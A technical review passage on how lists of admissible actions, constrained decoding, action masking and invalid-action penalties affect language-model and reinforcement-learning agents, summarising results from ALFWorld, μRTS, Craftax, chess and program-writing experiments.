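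Tan and colleagues also tried dividing by the number of tokens, and found that this overcorrects when a word consists of several tokens. For example, LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" is typically up to 20%, but "op" then follows with a probability of 90–99%. If the two probabilities are 10% and 95%, the whole word has a probability of 9.5%, but averaging the log-probabilities over the two tokens gives the equivalent of 31%. Dividing by the number of words avoids this, and they report that it made training faster and more stable.

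Normalisation can also even out the choice between commands of the same length, where there is no length bias to correct. Suppose two four-word commands have log-probabilities of −4 and −8. Without normalisation, the agent picks the likelier one 98% of the time. Dividing both log-probabilities by four lowers that to 73%. This may help an agent explore during training, but the result is no longer the model's own distribution over the list.

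The scores also depend on wording. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out an article, as in `pick up tomato`, makes the noun extremely improbable, and that repeating a noun in the description of the scene makes commands containing it more probable. They recommend mentioning the objects that the agent should favour. Such mentions bias the scores if a designer wants to know which commands the model would rank highest without such hints.

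### Blocking tokens

In *constrained decoding*, the model writes its command one token at a time, choosing only from tokens that can still lead to an allowed output. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next.

For a list of commands, the parser can be a *prefix tree*, which stores shared beginnings once. If the list is `open cabinet 1`, `go to fridge 1` and `go to drawer 1`, the model can start only with "open" or "go". After "go" it can write only "to", and after that it has a choice between "fridge" and "drawer". A grammar does the same job when the commands have slots that could contain too many things to list, such as a search query. At each position, the software sets the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

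$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V} p(t \mid x_{<i})} \quad \text{for } x_i \in V,$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability, $x_{<i}$ is the text so far and $V$ is the set of allowed tokens.

A prefix tree that the software rebuilds from the admissible-action list at every step prevents the model from generating malformed or inadmissible actions. With a grammar made from action templates alone, the model can still generate inadmissible actions, as long as they are well formed.

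The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell models over the internet often withhold. A model's tokens also rarely line up with the units of a grammar, since one token may cover the end of one unit and the start of the next. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that handling this mismatch badly can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes an algorithm, DOMINO, that interferes with the model's usual tokens as little as possible.

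### How blocking tokens distorts the choice

Blocking has a less obvious problem, which arises even when the tokens line up perfectly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model about to write a command gives "open" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "take" a probability of 0.1. Most of what it would write after "open" refers to things that are not in this room, and only 1% is on the list. After "take", 90% of what it would write is on the list.

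Both words can begin a listed command, so the mask allows both, and the model writes "open" 90% of the time. It then has to finish with a listed command, however improbable. Among the complete commands that are on the list, the model's own preference is very different:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%.$$

Masking has raised the probability of this choice from 9% to 90%. As in the detour to the cabinet, the agent carries out an action to which the model originally gave little probability. This case is harder to detect than the detour because the command in the log exactly matches the model's output.

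*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that begin with a one. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, 00000 should come up once in 17 times. With masking it comes up half the time, because the model starts with a zero half the time and then has only one way to continue. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the procedure keeps a beginning even when most of its likely continuations are errors, which amplifies improbable outputs.

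*AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal of a correction precisely. For any two allowed outputs $s$ and $s'$, the constraint $c$ should leave the ratio of their probabilities alone:

$$\frac{P(s \mid c)}{P(s' \mid c)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}.$$

Scoring every listed command without normalisation already has this property. In the example above, it would make "open" the first word 9% of the time. For a list of a few dozen commands, a designer can therefore avoid the distortion by scoring complete commands instead of masking tokens. The corrections below are for outputs too numerous to score one by one.

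### Correcting the distortion

The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete an allowed output without constraints. In the example, that means multiplying 0.9 by 0.01 and 0.1 by 0.9. But nobody knows the 0.01 and the 0.9 in advance, and calculating them exactly would mean summing over all possible continuations.

*Grammar-aligned decoding* estimates these chances by sampling. Its algorithm, ASAp, generates many outputs and uses them to keep adjusting the probabilities, which approach the right distribution in the long run. Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, an estimate that takes less computation. They sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar from the model, check which ones the grammar accepts, and train a very small network to predict acceptance from the parser's internal state and the next token. At run time, the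 network's prediction serves as the correction.

SHIM, ASAp and plain masking were compared on formulas about binary numbers and on database queries. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. SHIM's divergence from the ideal distribution was four to five times lower than that of plain masking and about ten times lower than ASAp's. This implies that ASAp, with the samples it had, did worse than masking with no correction. ASAp also ran up to 20 times slower than masking, while SHIM took at most 25% longer. SHIM has to learn each grammar beforehand, so it suits a fixed set of templates better than a list that changes after every action.

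*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs. The model can learn which beginnings to avoid under that grammar, but the training changes its original distribution.

The same distortion can occur across a series of actions, even when the agent chooses each action as a whole, because an action may be allowed now but make it unlikely that the rest of the series will be valid. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies this in a simulated customer-service task. The agent takes up to six actions, chosen from authenticating the customer, checking who owns the order, reading, refunding and stopping. A series is valid only if it contains exactly one successful refund that comes after authentication, at least one read and a check that confirms ownership. In this report's terms, that is a rule about permitted actions, but the mathematics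 is the same. Only 60 series are valid, and the simulated policy would produce one of them about 0.3% of the time.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the agent complete a series, discards it if it is invalid, and starts again. This took 1,557 steps per valid series. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) records beginnings that cannot lead to a valid series and steers later attempts away from them. Stateful CARS also stores a summary of the situation at each dead end, such as "not authenticated, two actions left", so that it can recognise the same dead end after a different history. Stateful CARS needed about seven steps per valid series.

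Shihab and colleagues compared the resulting distribution with the exact one, which they could calculate because the task is so small. They used the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For Stateful CARS, the distance was zero up to rounding error. The strongest step-by-step mask they could build, which removed every forbidden action and every action from which no valid series was possible, had a distance of 0.74. When small Qwen2.5 models supplied the probabilities and valid series were rare, the mask's distance ranged from 0.36 to 0.97.

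The practical case for Stateful CARS is weak, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary CARS, given the same information, is just as exact and needed about 6% fewer steps. Both were equally fast on a graphics processor. The calculation behind Stateful CARS can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In one test with three possible actions, the number of histories to consider almost tripled with each additional step. A trial on 15 retail tasks with a live agent was too small to show any effect on success. So there is strong evidence that masking changes what an agent does, but not yet that undoing the change improves its performance.

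### Constrained decoding of web API calls

Many software agents act by calling a web API, through which one program sends requests to another over the internet. A request needs an address, a method such as GET or POST, and arguments, and the service's published specification defines which combinations are allowed. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically translates these specifications into constraints on the model's output. After the model writes the method, the software allows only addresses that accept it. After the model writes the address, the software allows only that address's arguments and doesn't let the model end the argument list until it includes all the required ones.

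The tests covered 24 openly available models from 2023 and 2024, mostly on 395 tasks involving services such as Slack and Google Calendar. One model could not run with the constraints. Without constraints, 31% of the combinations of address and method had been illegal. With them, illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero, as the design guarantees. The average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28% when the model had to write the whole request, and from 26% to 57% when it only had to supply the arguments. These averages exclude models that produced no working code. Several of those models did produce working code with the constraints, so the averages before and after cover slightly different sets of models.

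Even with the constraints, 43% of the requests in the easier version were wrong. A legal request can still be wrong, for example by putting the meeting on the wrong day.

The constraints also reduced the share of outputs that ran at all, from 92% to 81% for whole requests and from 98% to 85% for arguments. (The paper labels these figures as shares of code that did *not* run, but it describes the change as a deterioration, so the label must be a slip.) Maninger and colleagues suggest that the distortion from masking may explain the drop. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although they used an unoptimised prototype, and other implementations add almost no delay. On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real projects, the constraints made 6 of 23 models less accurate at writing whole requests. The worst affected was the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters,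 whose share of correct requests fell by 82%.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

A strict format could harm reasoning by leaving no room for it, as with the one-token answers in *Reflect-RL*, or by forcing the model into wording it would not normally use. Designers can largely avoid the first problem by constraining only the action. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the reasoning comes before the marker that opens the action, so a decoder could start blocking tokens only after that marker. Maninger and colleagues' software already works this way. Each of its rules has one condition that switches it on and another that switches it off, and the surrounding code stays unconstrained.

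Wording is harder to handle because a request can be written correctly in more than one way. Maninger and colleagues accept only one, and note that some models may do better with another. Accuracy drops for a similar reason in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, where a clumsy constraint forces the model to split its text into unusual tokens. Neither study directly measures reasoning in an agent, but both suggest that a constraint does the least damage when it permits everything the model might reasonably write.

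*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) compares what the constraint allows with what the task requires when models write program code. When the two match well, constrained decoding helps small models more than large ones. The models tested ranged from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion. If the pattern continues beyond that range, frontier models have less to gain from a strict format because they make fewer of the errors it prevents.

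## How does the constraint change reinforcement learning?

An agent in training tries many actions that cannot work. A designer can set the probability of these actions to zero, which is called *action masking*, or let the agent try them and subtract a penalty from its reward. Masking has worked far better with small networks trained from scratch. Several recent language-model agents train with penalties instead, because a penalty lets the model reason in its own words before it acts.

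### Why masking leaves the gradient correct

A policy network gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Masking replaces the logit of every inadmissible action with a huge negative number before the softmax:

$$\pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{m_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{m_b(s)}}, \qquad m_a(s) = \begin{cases} l_a(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is admissible in } s,\\ -10^8 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

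where $l_a(s)$ is the network's own logit for action $a$ in state $s$. The builders of well-known agents for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied on this method but gave it only a few sentences in their papers. Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, and most of them are impossible at any given moment.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, supplied the missing justification. Training moves the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction of the *policy gradient*, the direction that increases the expected reward $J$ fastest:

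$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi'_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The mask comes from outside the network, so it wasn't obvious that this formula would still give the right direction. The proof is short. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'$ is an ordinary differentiable policy, and the standard theorem about policy gradients applies to it.

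The paper's example has four actions with equal logits. The agent picks $a_0$ and earns a reward of 1. The table gives the resulting gradient for each logit, with and without a mask on the inadmissible action $a_2$.

| Action | Probability, no mask | Push on logit | Probability, masked | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ (chosen) | 25% | +0.75 | 33% | +0.67 |
| $a_1$ | 25% | −0.25 | 33% | −0.33 |
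| $a_2$ (inadmissible) | 25% | −0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 25% | −0.25 | 33% | −0.33 |

The mask rescales the probabilities and also changes the update. It leaves the score of $a_2$ unchanged, whereas an unmasked update would lower it even though the agent never tried that action.

The result does not establish whether the mask is correct. If a list wrongly omits an action, as Jericho's omits `read leaflet`, the agent will never take that action, however long it trains. An agent that is only penalized for failed commands could still discover it.

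The gradient calculation also has to include the mask. Huang and Ontañón tested "naive" masking, in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but the update uses the unmasked ones. It often earned good scores, but the policy changed much more between updates than with any other method they tested, although PPO is designed to keep those changes small. The same mistake would be easy to make with a language model, where one program often generates the text and another recomputes its probabilities for training, if only the first program blocks tokens.

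### Masking against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared the methods in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent earns one point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. To give an order, the agent first selects a square on the map, and the order fails unless one of its own idle units is there. Usually only two squares qualify, so a random choice is less likely to be valid on a larger map.

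The penalties tested were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the choice of target for an attack, so the masked agent could still give some impossible orders. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the scores are averages over four runs. A score of 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | Chance that a random square works | Score with mask | Score with the best penalty | Score when the mask is removed after training |
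|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On all but the smallest map, the penalised agents learned almost nothing about harvesting, though most learned to avoid invalid actions. On the 10 × 10 map, the agents with a penalty of 1 selected no invalid units in their final episodes and scored zero. They took 3.4% of the training time to get their first reward, compared with 0.05% for the masked agents.

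The size of the penalty was also hard to set. On the 4 × 4 map, the agent solved the task with a penalty of 0.01, solved it less reliably with 0.1, and scored zero with 1.

The last column of the table matters for any agent that has a list of admissible actions in the simulator but won't have one in use. Once the mask was removed, the agents trained with it kept some useful behaviour, but on the largest map they selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps, because they had never had a reason to learn which units they could command.

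### Valid action suppression

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for why training without masking goes so badly. Suppose an agent has to walk down a long corridor to a staircase and then use the action `descend`. The action never works in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. But the network uses the same weights in every state, so `descend` also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. When the agent finally arrives, it almost never tries `descend`. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*.

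Their theorem covers softmax policies whose logits are linear in a set of features,

$$l_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a,$$

where the vector $\phi(s)$ describes the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. Suppose $a$ is inadmissible in every state visited so far. On average, one training step then changes the logit of $a$ at the unvisited state $s^*$ by $-\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\bigr].$$

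Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the average is over visited states, and the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ measures how much better or worse $a$ is than what the policy does on average in $s$. The more the features of $s^*$ resemble those of the visited states, the larger the push. Adding up the pushes over all the training steps before the agent first reaches $s^*$ gives a total $K$. If all $n$ actions started out equally likely, then

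$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

The $n$ remains in the denominator because the changes to the logits sum to zero across the actions, so when the logit for `descend` falls, the logits for the other actions rise by the same total. With ten actions and $K = 5$, the bound is $e^{-5}/10$, or about 0.07%. An agent that began with a 10% chance of trying `descend` at the staircase would now try it there at most about once in 1,500 steps.

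The theorem has two main conditions, that the features overlap, so that $\kappa$ is positive, and that the inadmissible action is bad enough for training to push it down. Zabounidis and colleagues state the second condition as the action being worse than the best valid action, but their proof needs a stronger one. Suppose a state has two valid actions worth 1 and −10, and an inadmissible one that does nothing and is worth 0. If all three are equally likely, the average is −3, so training makes the inadmissible action *more* likely. The proof works if the inadmissible action is worse than the policy's average in the states the policy visits. That is often true, but not where most valid actions are dangerous.

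The bound falls exponentially with $K$, but not necessarily with training time, because $K$ need not grow steadily during training. Each push is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the pushes get weaker as the action gets rarer there.

A common way to keep an agent exploring is an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a minimum probability that such a bonus should preserve:

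$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the size of the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount. With the values from the μRTS experiments ($\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$) and a largest reward of 1, this comes to $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is no protection at all. A larger bonus would raise the minimum but make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

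### Suppression in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid in a typical state. Its `descend` action works only when the player is standing on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. The MiniHack task has 11 actions, and the agent has to open doors as it moves through a series of rooms and corridors.

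In Craftax without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing `descend` in states where it would work fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps, and recovered only once the agent reached ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when the agent was next to one fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With the mask, both probabilities were between 50% and 100%.

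The effect on final scores was much smaller. After a billion steps of Craftax, the strongest type of network scored 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without. In a simpler version of the game, the same type of network did slightly better without the mask (19.2 against 18.9), and in MiniHack agents reached the maximum score with and without it. In these games, suppression mainly slowed learning, and the agents trained long enough to recover. An agent with less training might not have recovered.

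The mask in these experiments also excluded walking into lava, which is admissible because the game will carry it out, but which kills the player. Some of the masked agent's advantage may therefore come from this safety rule rather than from excluding inadmissible actions.

The experiments included no language models, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to them. A language model computes its token scores by multiplying features by weights, then applies a softmax, so the mechanism could operate there too. But the theorem assumes fixed features, a separate set of weights for each action, and actions that all start equally likely. A language model's features change as it trains, its commands share tokens, and it starts with strong preferences, such as using stairs when it reads that there are stairs.

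### Predicting which actions are admissible

Masking prevents suppression but leaves the agent dependent on the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from their trained Craftax agent, its score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, a much worse collapse than in μRTS. Training with the mask did not require the network to distinguish states where an action works from states where it doesn't, and its features for the two remained very similar, with a correlation of about 0.8.

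Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask. For each action, they add a small output that estimates the probability that the action is admissible in the current state. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers and the agent still acts with the true mask. After training, the agent masks every action whose estimated probability is 50% or less. The extra task lowered the correlation to about 0.4, and the predictions were 99% accurate.

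A few errors on rare actions can ruin the policy even when the mask predictor is highly accurate overall, because most predictions are easy. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore give more weight to an error the more it would change what the agent does. In Craftax, an agent using predicted masks scored 43.2 with this weighting and 21.2 with a standard method that concentrates on hard examples but ignores their effect on the policy.

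The network scored 48.8 with the true masks and 43.2 with its own predicted masks, a drop of about 11%. The paper gives the drop as 2% because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent trained without any mask. For a designer whose agent will have no list of valid actions in use, training without a mask worked equally well in the end. Training with the predictor still avoids the long period of suppression, and designers can inspect and correct its estimates one action at a time.

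### Early results with language models

Many of the difficulties above come from starting with an untrained network. In 2023 and 2024, two groups showed how much changes when the policy is a language model that scores every command on a short list. Both used models that are small and old by today's standards.

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, on a mixture of tasks in BabyAI-Text, such as fetching an object or finding the right key for a door. It succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. After 1.5 million steps, two other agents that read the same text, DRRN and a copy of Flan-T5 with almost none of its language training, were still below 20%. A third agent, which received the grid as symbols instead of text, almost reached 40%. The comparison with the copy is the most informative. It suggests that the gain came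 from what Flan-T5 had already learned rather than from its size or design, but the copy also chose its actions through a new output layer, so the two agents differed in more than their training.

Carta and colleagues then varied the number of actions in a task that needs only three, for turning and walking. They first added three actions that are useless for this task, such as picking things up, and then three more, such as "sleep" and "think". Flan-T5 learned just as fast with nine actions as with three, while the other agents slowed down. Carta and colleagues suggest that the language model quickly learned to disregard the useless actions. If so, its general knowledge partly served as a mask. However, nine actions is a short list, and the experiment tested irrelevant actions rather than a large number of inadmissible ones.

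The trained model depended heavily on the wording of its commands. When Carta and colleagues replaced them with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87%, to 12%, which was still above Flan-T5's 1% before training. Invented names for the objects, such as "faze dax", reduced success by only 13%. The agent had seen many objects during training but always the same six commands, so training had never required it to recognise a command in different words. An agent trained with one set of ALFWorld templates could have similar trouble with another set that replaces `put` with `move`.

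Tan and colleagues used longer commands and a larger model, LLaMA. They compared TWOSOME with a small network trained from scratch with PPO. Two tasks were to make salads in the cooking game Overcooked. The other two, in VirtualHome, were to heat a pancake and to settle down in front of the television with milk and chips. The television task is tricky because an agent with both hands full has to put something down before it can switch on the television. The table gives success rates over three training runs.

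| Task | Small network with PPO | LLaMA before training | TWOSOME without length normalisation | TWOSOME with word normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 100% | 36% | 67% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Heating a pancake | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Television with snacks | 33% | 45% | 67% | 100% |

The 67% entries mean that two runs learned the task and one failed, so they reflect instability more than partial skill. The rates also don't measure learning speed, which differed greatly. TWOSOME learned the second salad from about 80,000 samples, while the small network needed more than 500,000 steps.

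In VirtualHome, the small network learned nothing until Tan and colleagues masked every action unrelated to the task. The figures in its column for the two household tasks are from after that change. The pattern is the same as in μRTS, except that in VirtualHome a person had to decide which actions were relevant.

The trained model also did well on new tasks. After learning to heat a pancake, it succeeded every time at heating four other foods, washing a plate and doing laundry. The untrained model's success rate on these six tasks ranged from 35% to 85%. But training the language model took a lot of computation, because the software had to score every valid command at every step. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a small network from scratch is far faster and takes far less computation.

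### Free reasoning with a penalty

Both of these systems score fixed commands without letting the model reason first. More recent systems, such as those of Wang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, let the model reason freely before it chooses from the list of actions in its prompt. In Wang and colleagues' system, only a penalty of 0.1 discourages invalid actions, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

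Under GRPO, the effect of such a penalty depends on the other attempts in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed under these rewards, a failed attempt with no invalid actions gets a training signal of −0.56, and one with five gets −0.67. The difference is small because the gap between success and failure accounts for most of the variation in the group's rewards.

If all eight attempts fail, and four of them contain five invalid actions each while the other four contain none, the rewards differ only because of the penalties. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the attempts without invalid actions get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the penalties are. This can be useful early on, when the agent never succeeds and would otherwise learn nothing. But it also rewards attempts that avoid invalid actions without making progress, such as one in which the agent opens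 and closes the same cabinet until its time runs out. The penalised agents in μRTS ended up with a policy of this sort.

A language model probably runs less risk of this than the μRTS agents did. It can read the list, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error which actions are possible, and the penalty only has to correct occasional lapses. The μRTS results are therefore a poor guide to how well penalties work for language models. Neither μRTS nor Craftax provides a controlled comparison, which would train the same language model once with a true mask and once with a penalty.

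### Masks stated in words

A list of allowed actions in the prompt can also steer exploration. In verbalized action masking (*VAM*; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the list gets shorter each time the model fails to find the best action. The method was tested on chess.

The prompt contains the position, all the legal moves and a second list of allowed moves. The model reasons and then writes one move. If the move is on the second list, the reward is a score between 0 and 1 from the chess program Stockfish, based on the chances of winning or drawing. If the move is missing, malformed or not on the list, the attempt ends with a fixed penalty:

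$$\tilde R(s, M, a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } a \in M,\\ -\text{penalty} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the list of allowed moves. Despite the name, this is a penalty and not a mask in the sense of Huang and Ontañón, since the model can still write a forbidden move. It would amount to a true mask only if the penalty were infinite and the model learned the best possible policy.

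The problem that VAM addresses is repetition. If all eight attempts in a group choose the same move, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. The procedure for each training position is as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts with every legal move allowed.
2. If one of them is the move that Stockfish rates best, sampling stops.
3. Otherwise, the software removes all the moves the model has tried from the allowed list, and the model makes eight more attempts.
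4. After four rounds, sampling stops in any case, and the model trains on all the groups.

The best move always stays on the list, because sampling stops as soon as the model finds it.

A comparison experiment suggests that, without the constraint, a model would often fail to try the best move. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for each of 100,000 positions. Only 5.7% of the 800,000 answers matched the dataset's solution. At that rate, a group of eight would contain the solution at most 38% of the time, and less often if some positions are harder than others. For the 7-billion-parameter version, 8.9% of answers matched.

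Models trained with VAM solved more of 10,000 new chess puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO on the same positions and with the same number of attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model with VAM solved more than the 7-billion-parameter model without it. VAM models also played better moves on average in full games against a weak setting of Stockfish. For those games, Zhang and colleagues trained the VAM models on positions from play against Stockfish instead of the fixed set of positions, which improved play in full games but lowered puzzle scores.

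The ordinary GRPO models also received all the legal moves, so these gains come from shortening the list. Chess suits the method unusually well because its rules give an exact list of moves and Stockfish can rate each one. In a household task, nobody has a program that can rate opening a cabinet against walking to the fridge, so the software would have no way to determine when to stop removing actions.

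### A language model as a source of candidates

In the systems so far, training changes the language model itself. Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, keep the model fixed and use it to narrow the choices for a small value-learning network. At each step in ALFWorld, where there can be up to 50 admissible actions, their agent does the following:

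1. A version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters reads the situation and the admissible actions and writes five answers. Simple rules turn each answer into an action, giving a set $C$ of candidates.
2. The small network estimates the Q-value of each candidate.
3. The agent chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ strongly favours the highest value.

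With many more than five answers, this would approach the distribution

$$q(a \mid s) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\; e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

which multiplies the language model's opinion, $p_{\text{LM}}$, by what the agent has learned from reward. Statisticians call the first factor a *prior*.

The shorter list also reduces overestimation of Q-values, because Yan and colleagues take the maximum in each update over only the candidates. In the earlier example of worthless actions with random errors, the highest of 50 estimates averages about 2.2 and the highest of five about 1.2. They report that the prior reduced the number of samples needed to learn from recorded data by more than 90%.

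Since the language model doesn't change, training cannot suppress its proposals, but an action it rarely proposes remains hard to find. If the model proposes the necessary action 5% of the time, five answers will include it on only 23% of visits to that state. If the model never proposes it, reward cannot help. Yan and colleagues also tried a softer constraint, in which a small language model learns from reward and is penalized for departing from the larger model's proposals. The small model can still choose an action the larger one didn't propose.

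### Does the list depend on human knowledge?

Wen, Wan and colleagues objected in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) that GLAM and TWOSOME work only because people restricted the actions by hand. Restricting them this way requires knowledge of the task, and it is impossible where the actions are open-ended, as in writing a program.

The objection applies to TWOSOME. Of its ten commands for heating a pancake, four are for walking to a room, and the other six all mention the pancake or the microwave. Whoever wrote that list had already solved much of the problem, so the agent mainly had to find the right order.

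Wen and colleagues' method, POAD, doesn't need a list. It treats each token as a separate decision with its own training signal. If the choice is between "walk to kitchen" and "walk to TV", only the last word matters, but a single signal for the whole command doesn't isolate its effect. Treating tokens separately also makes the search more manageable. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, choosing a whole command of length $k$ at once means choosing among $|V|^k$ possibilities, while choosing it token by token means making $k$ choices among $|V|$ each.

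Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so if each token counts as a time step, the first words of a long command get too little credit. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the first token of a five-token command receives 81% of the reward's value, but the first token of a 128-token program receives 0.15%. POAD avoids this by discounting only between actions, not between the tokens within an action. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme is the same as when each whole action counts as one time step.

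In Overcooked and VirtualHome, where the agent still chooses from about ten commands per state, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and matched or slightly exceeded its final performance. The more relevant test was writing programs of up to 128 tokens to classify data, which TWOSOME cannot be used for because there are too many possible programs to list. Each program scored between 0 and 1 for the accuracy of its predictions, or −1 if it failed to run. On all six datasets, POAD learned faster and reached better final scores than the method with the flawed discount. Wen and colleagues also compared the best program from each training run with the results of a GPT-4 system, but picking the best of thousands of attempts favours their method.

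One reply to the objection is that a list need not come from someone who knows the solution. Jericho finds its lists by trying commands, and TextWorld derives them from the game's rules. People wrote those rules, but not for a particular task, and the lists contain many useless actions. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to TWOSOME's ten commands than to ALFWorld's full list.

An agent without a list of admissible actions still depends on people. In the programming test, the Python interpreter determined which programs were valid, but Wen and colleagues set the penalty for a failed run at one point. They also note that their method needs a numerical reward, which is hard to obtain in some environments. POAD shows that an agent can learn from failed attempts when its admissible actions cannot be listed, provided that failures have minor consequences and are reliably detected,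 as when a program crashes on a test machine.

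## How many errors does the list prevent?

In ALFWorld, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model failed on 63% of its steps when the prompt contained the admissible-action list and on 98% when it did not. After further training, it failed on 14–20% of steps with the list and 50–65% without it. Che and colleagues collected these figures while studying whether agents act better after learning to predict the results of their actions. Their experiment tests the list directly, but only on one small model from 2024. Results from larger models suggest that the list matters less as models improve.

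### One model, with the list and without

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made 64 attempts at each task, with at most 30 steps per attempt. The percentages are consistent with the use of all 274 ALFWorld test tasks, which would mean about 17,500 attempts in each condition.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) prints a typical prompt that contains a list along with the last few observations and actions. Che and colleagues' no-list prompt has almost the same wording but replaces the list with eleven action templates, such as `take (object) from (receptacle)`. The experiment therefore compares a list with templates, and the model had some guidance on how to write a command in both conditions.

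The untrained model completed the task in 11.48% of attempts with the list and in 0.02% (about three of 17,500) without it. The share of steps that failed rose from 63.28% with the list to 98.38% without it. In a typical attempt, that is an increase from about 18 of 29 steps to almost all 30.

The first of these failure rates shows how little a list in the prompt guarantees, since most of the model's steps failed even though it was given every command that would have worked. The rate combines malformed and inadmissible actions, which Che and colleagues do not report separately. Their experiment on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, gives a hint about the proportions. There, a related model that reads screenshots ended 3% of its attempts with a run of replies that the software could not parse, and 43% by repeating an action too often. Malformed output was clearly the smaller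 problem in that test, although website tasks differ from kitchen tasks.

The two kinds of failure would be easy to log separately, since the software already has to distinguish them. In the ALFWorld setup of *Cortex* (2026), for example, a reply without a readable action produces a separate message, "No action found".

Almost every step failed without the list, perhaps partly because the model seldom mentioned particular objects. ALFWorld requires exact names, such as `drawer 3`. The untrained model's reasoning mentioned an object it had already observed on 45.6% of steps with the list, but on only 7.5% without it.

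The prompt may have contributed to this. It includes only the most recent observations, and the names of all the cabinets and drawers appear in the first one. If the window is as short as the two turns in *ARLArena*, those names soon drop out. After a few failed commands at the start, the prompt then contains repeated "Nothing happens" messages and no record of what is in the room. The list would restore the names at every step, so part of its benefit here may come from compensating for the short window.

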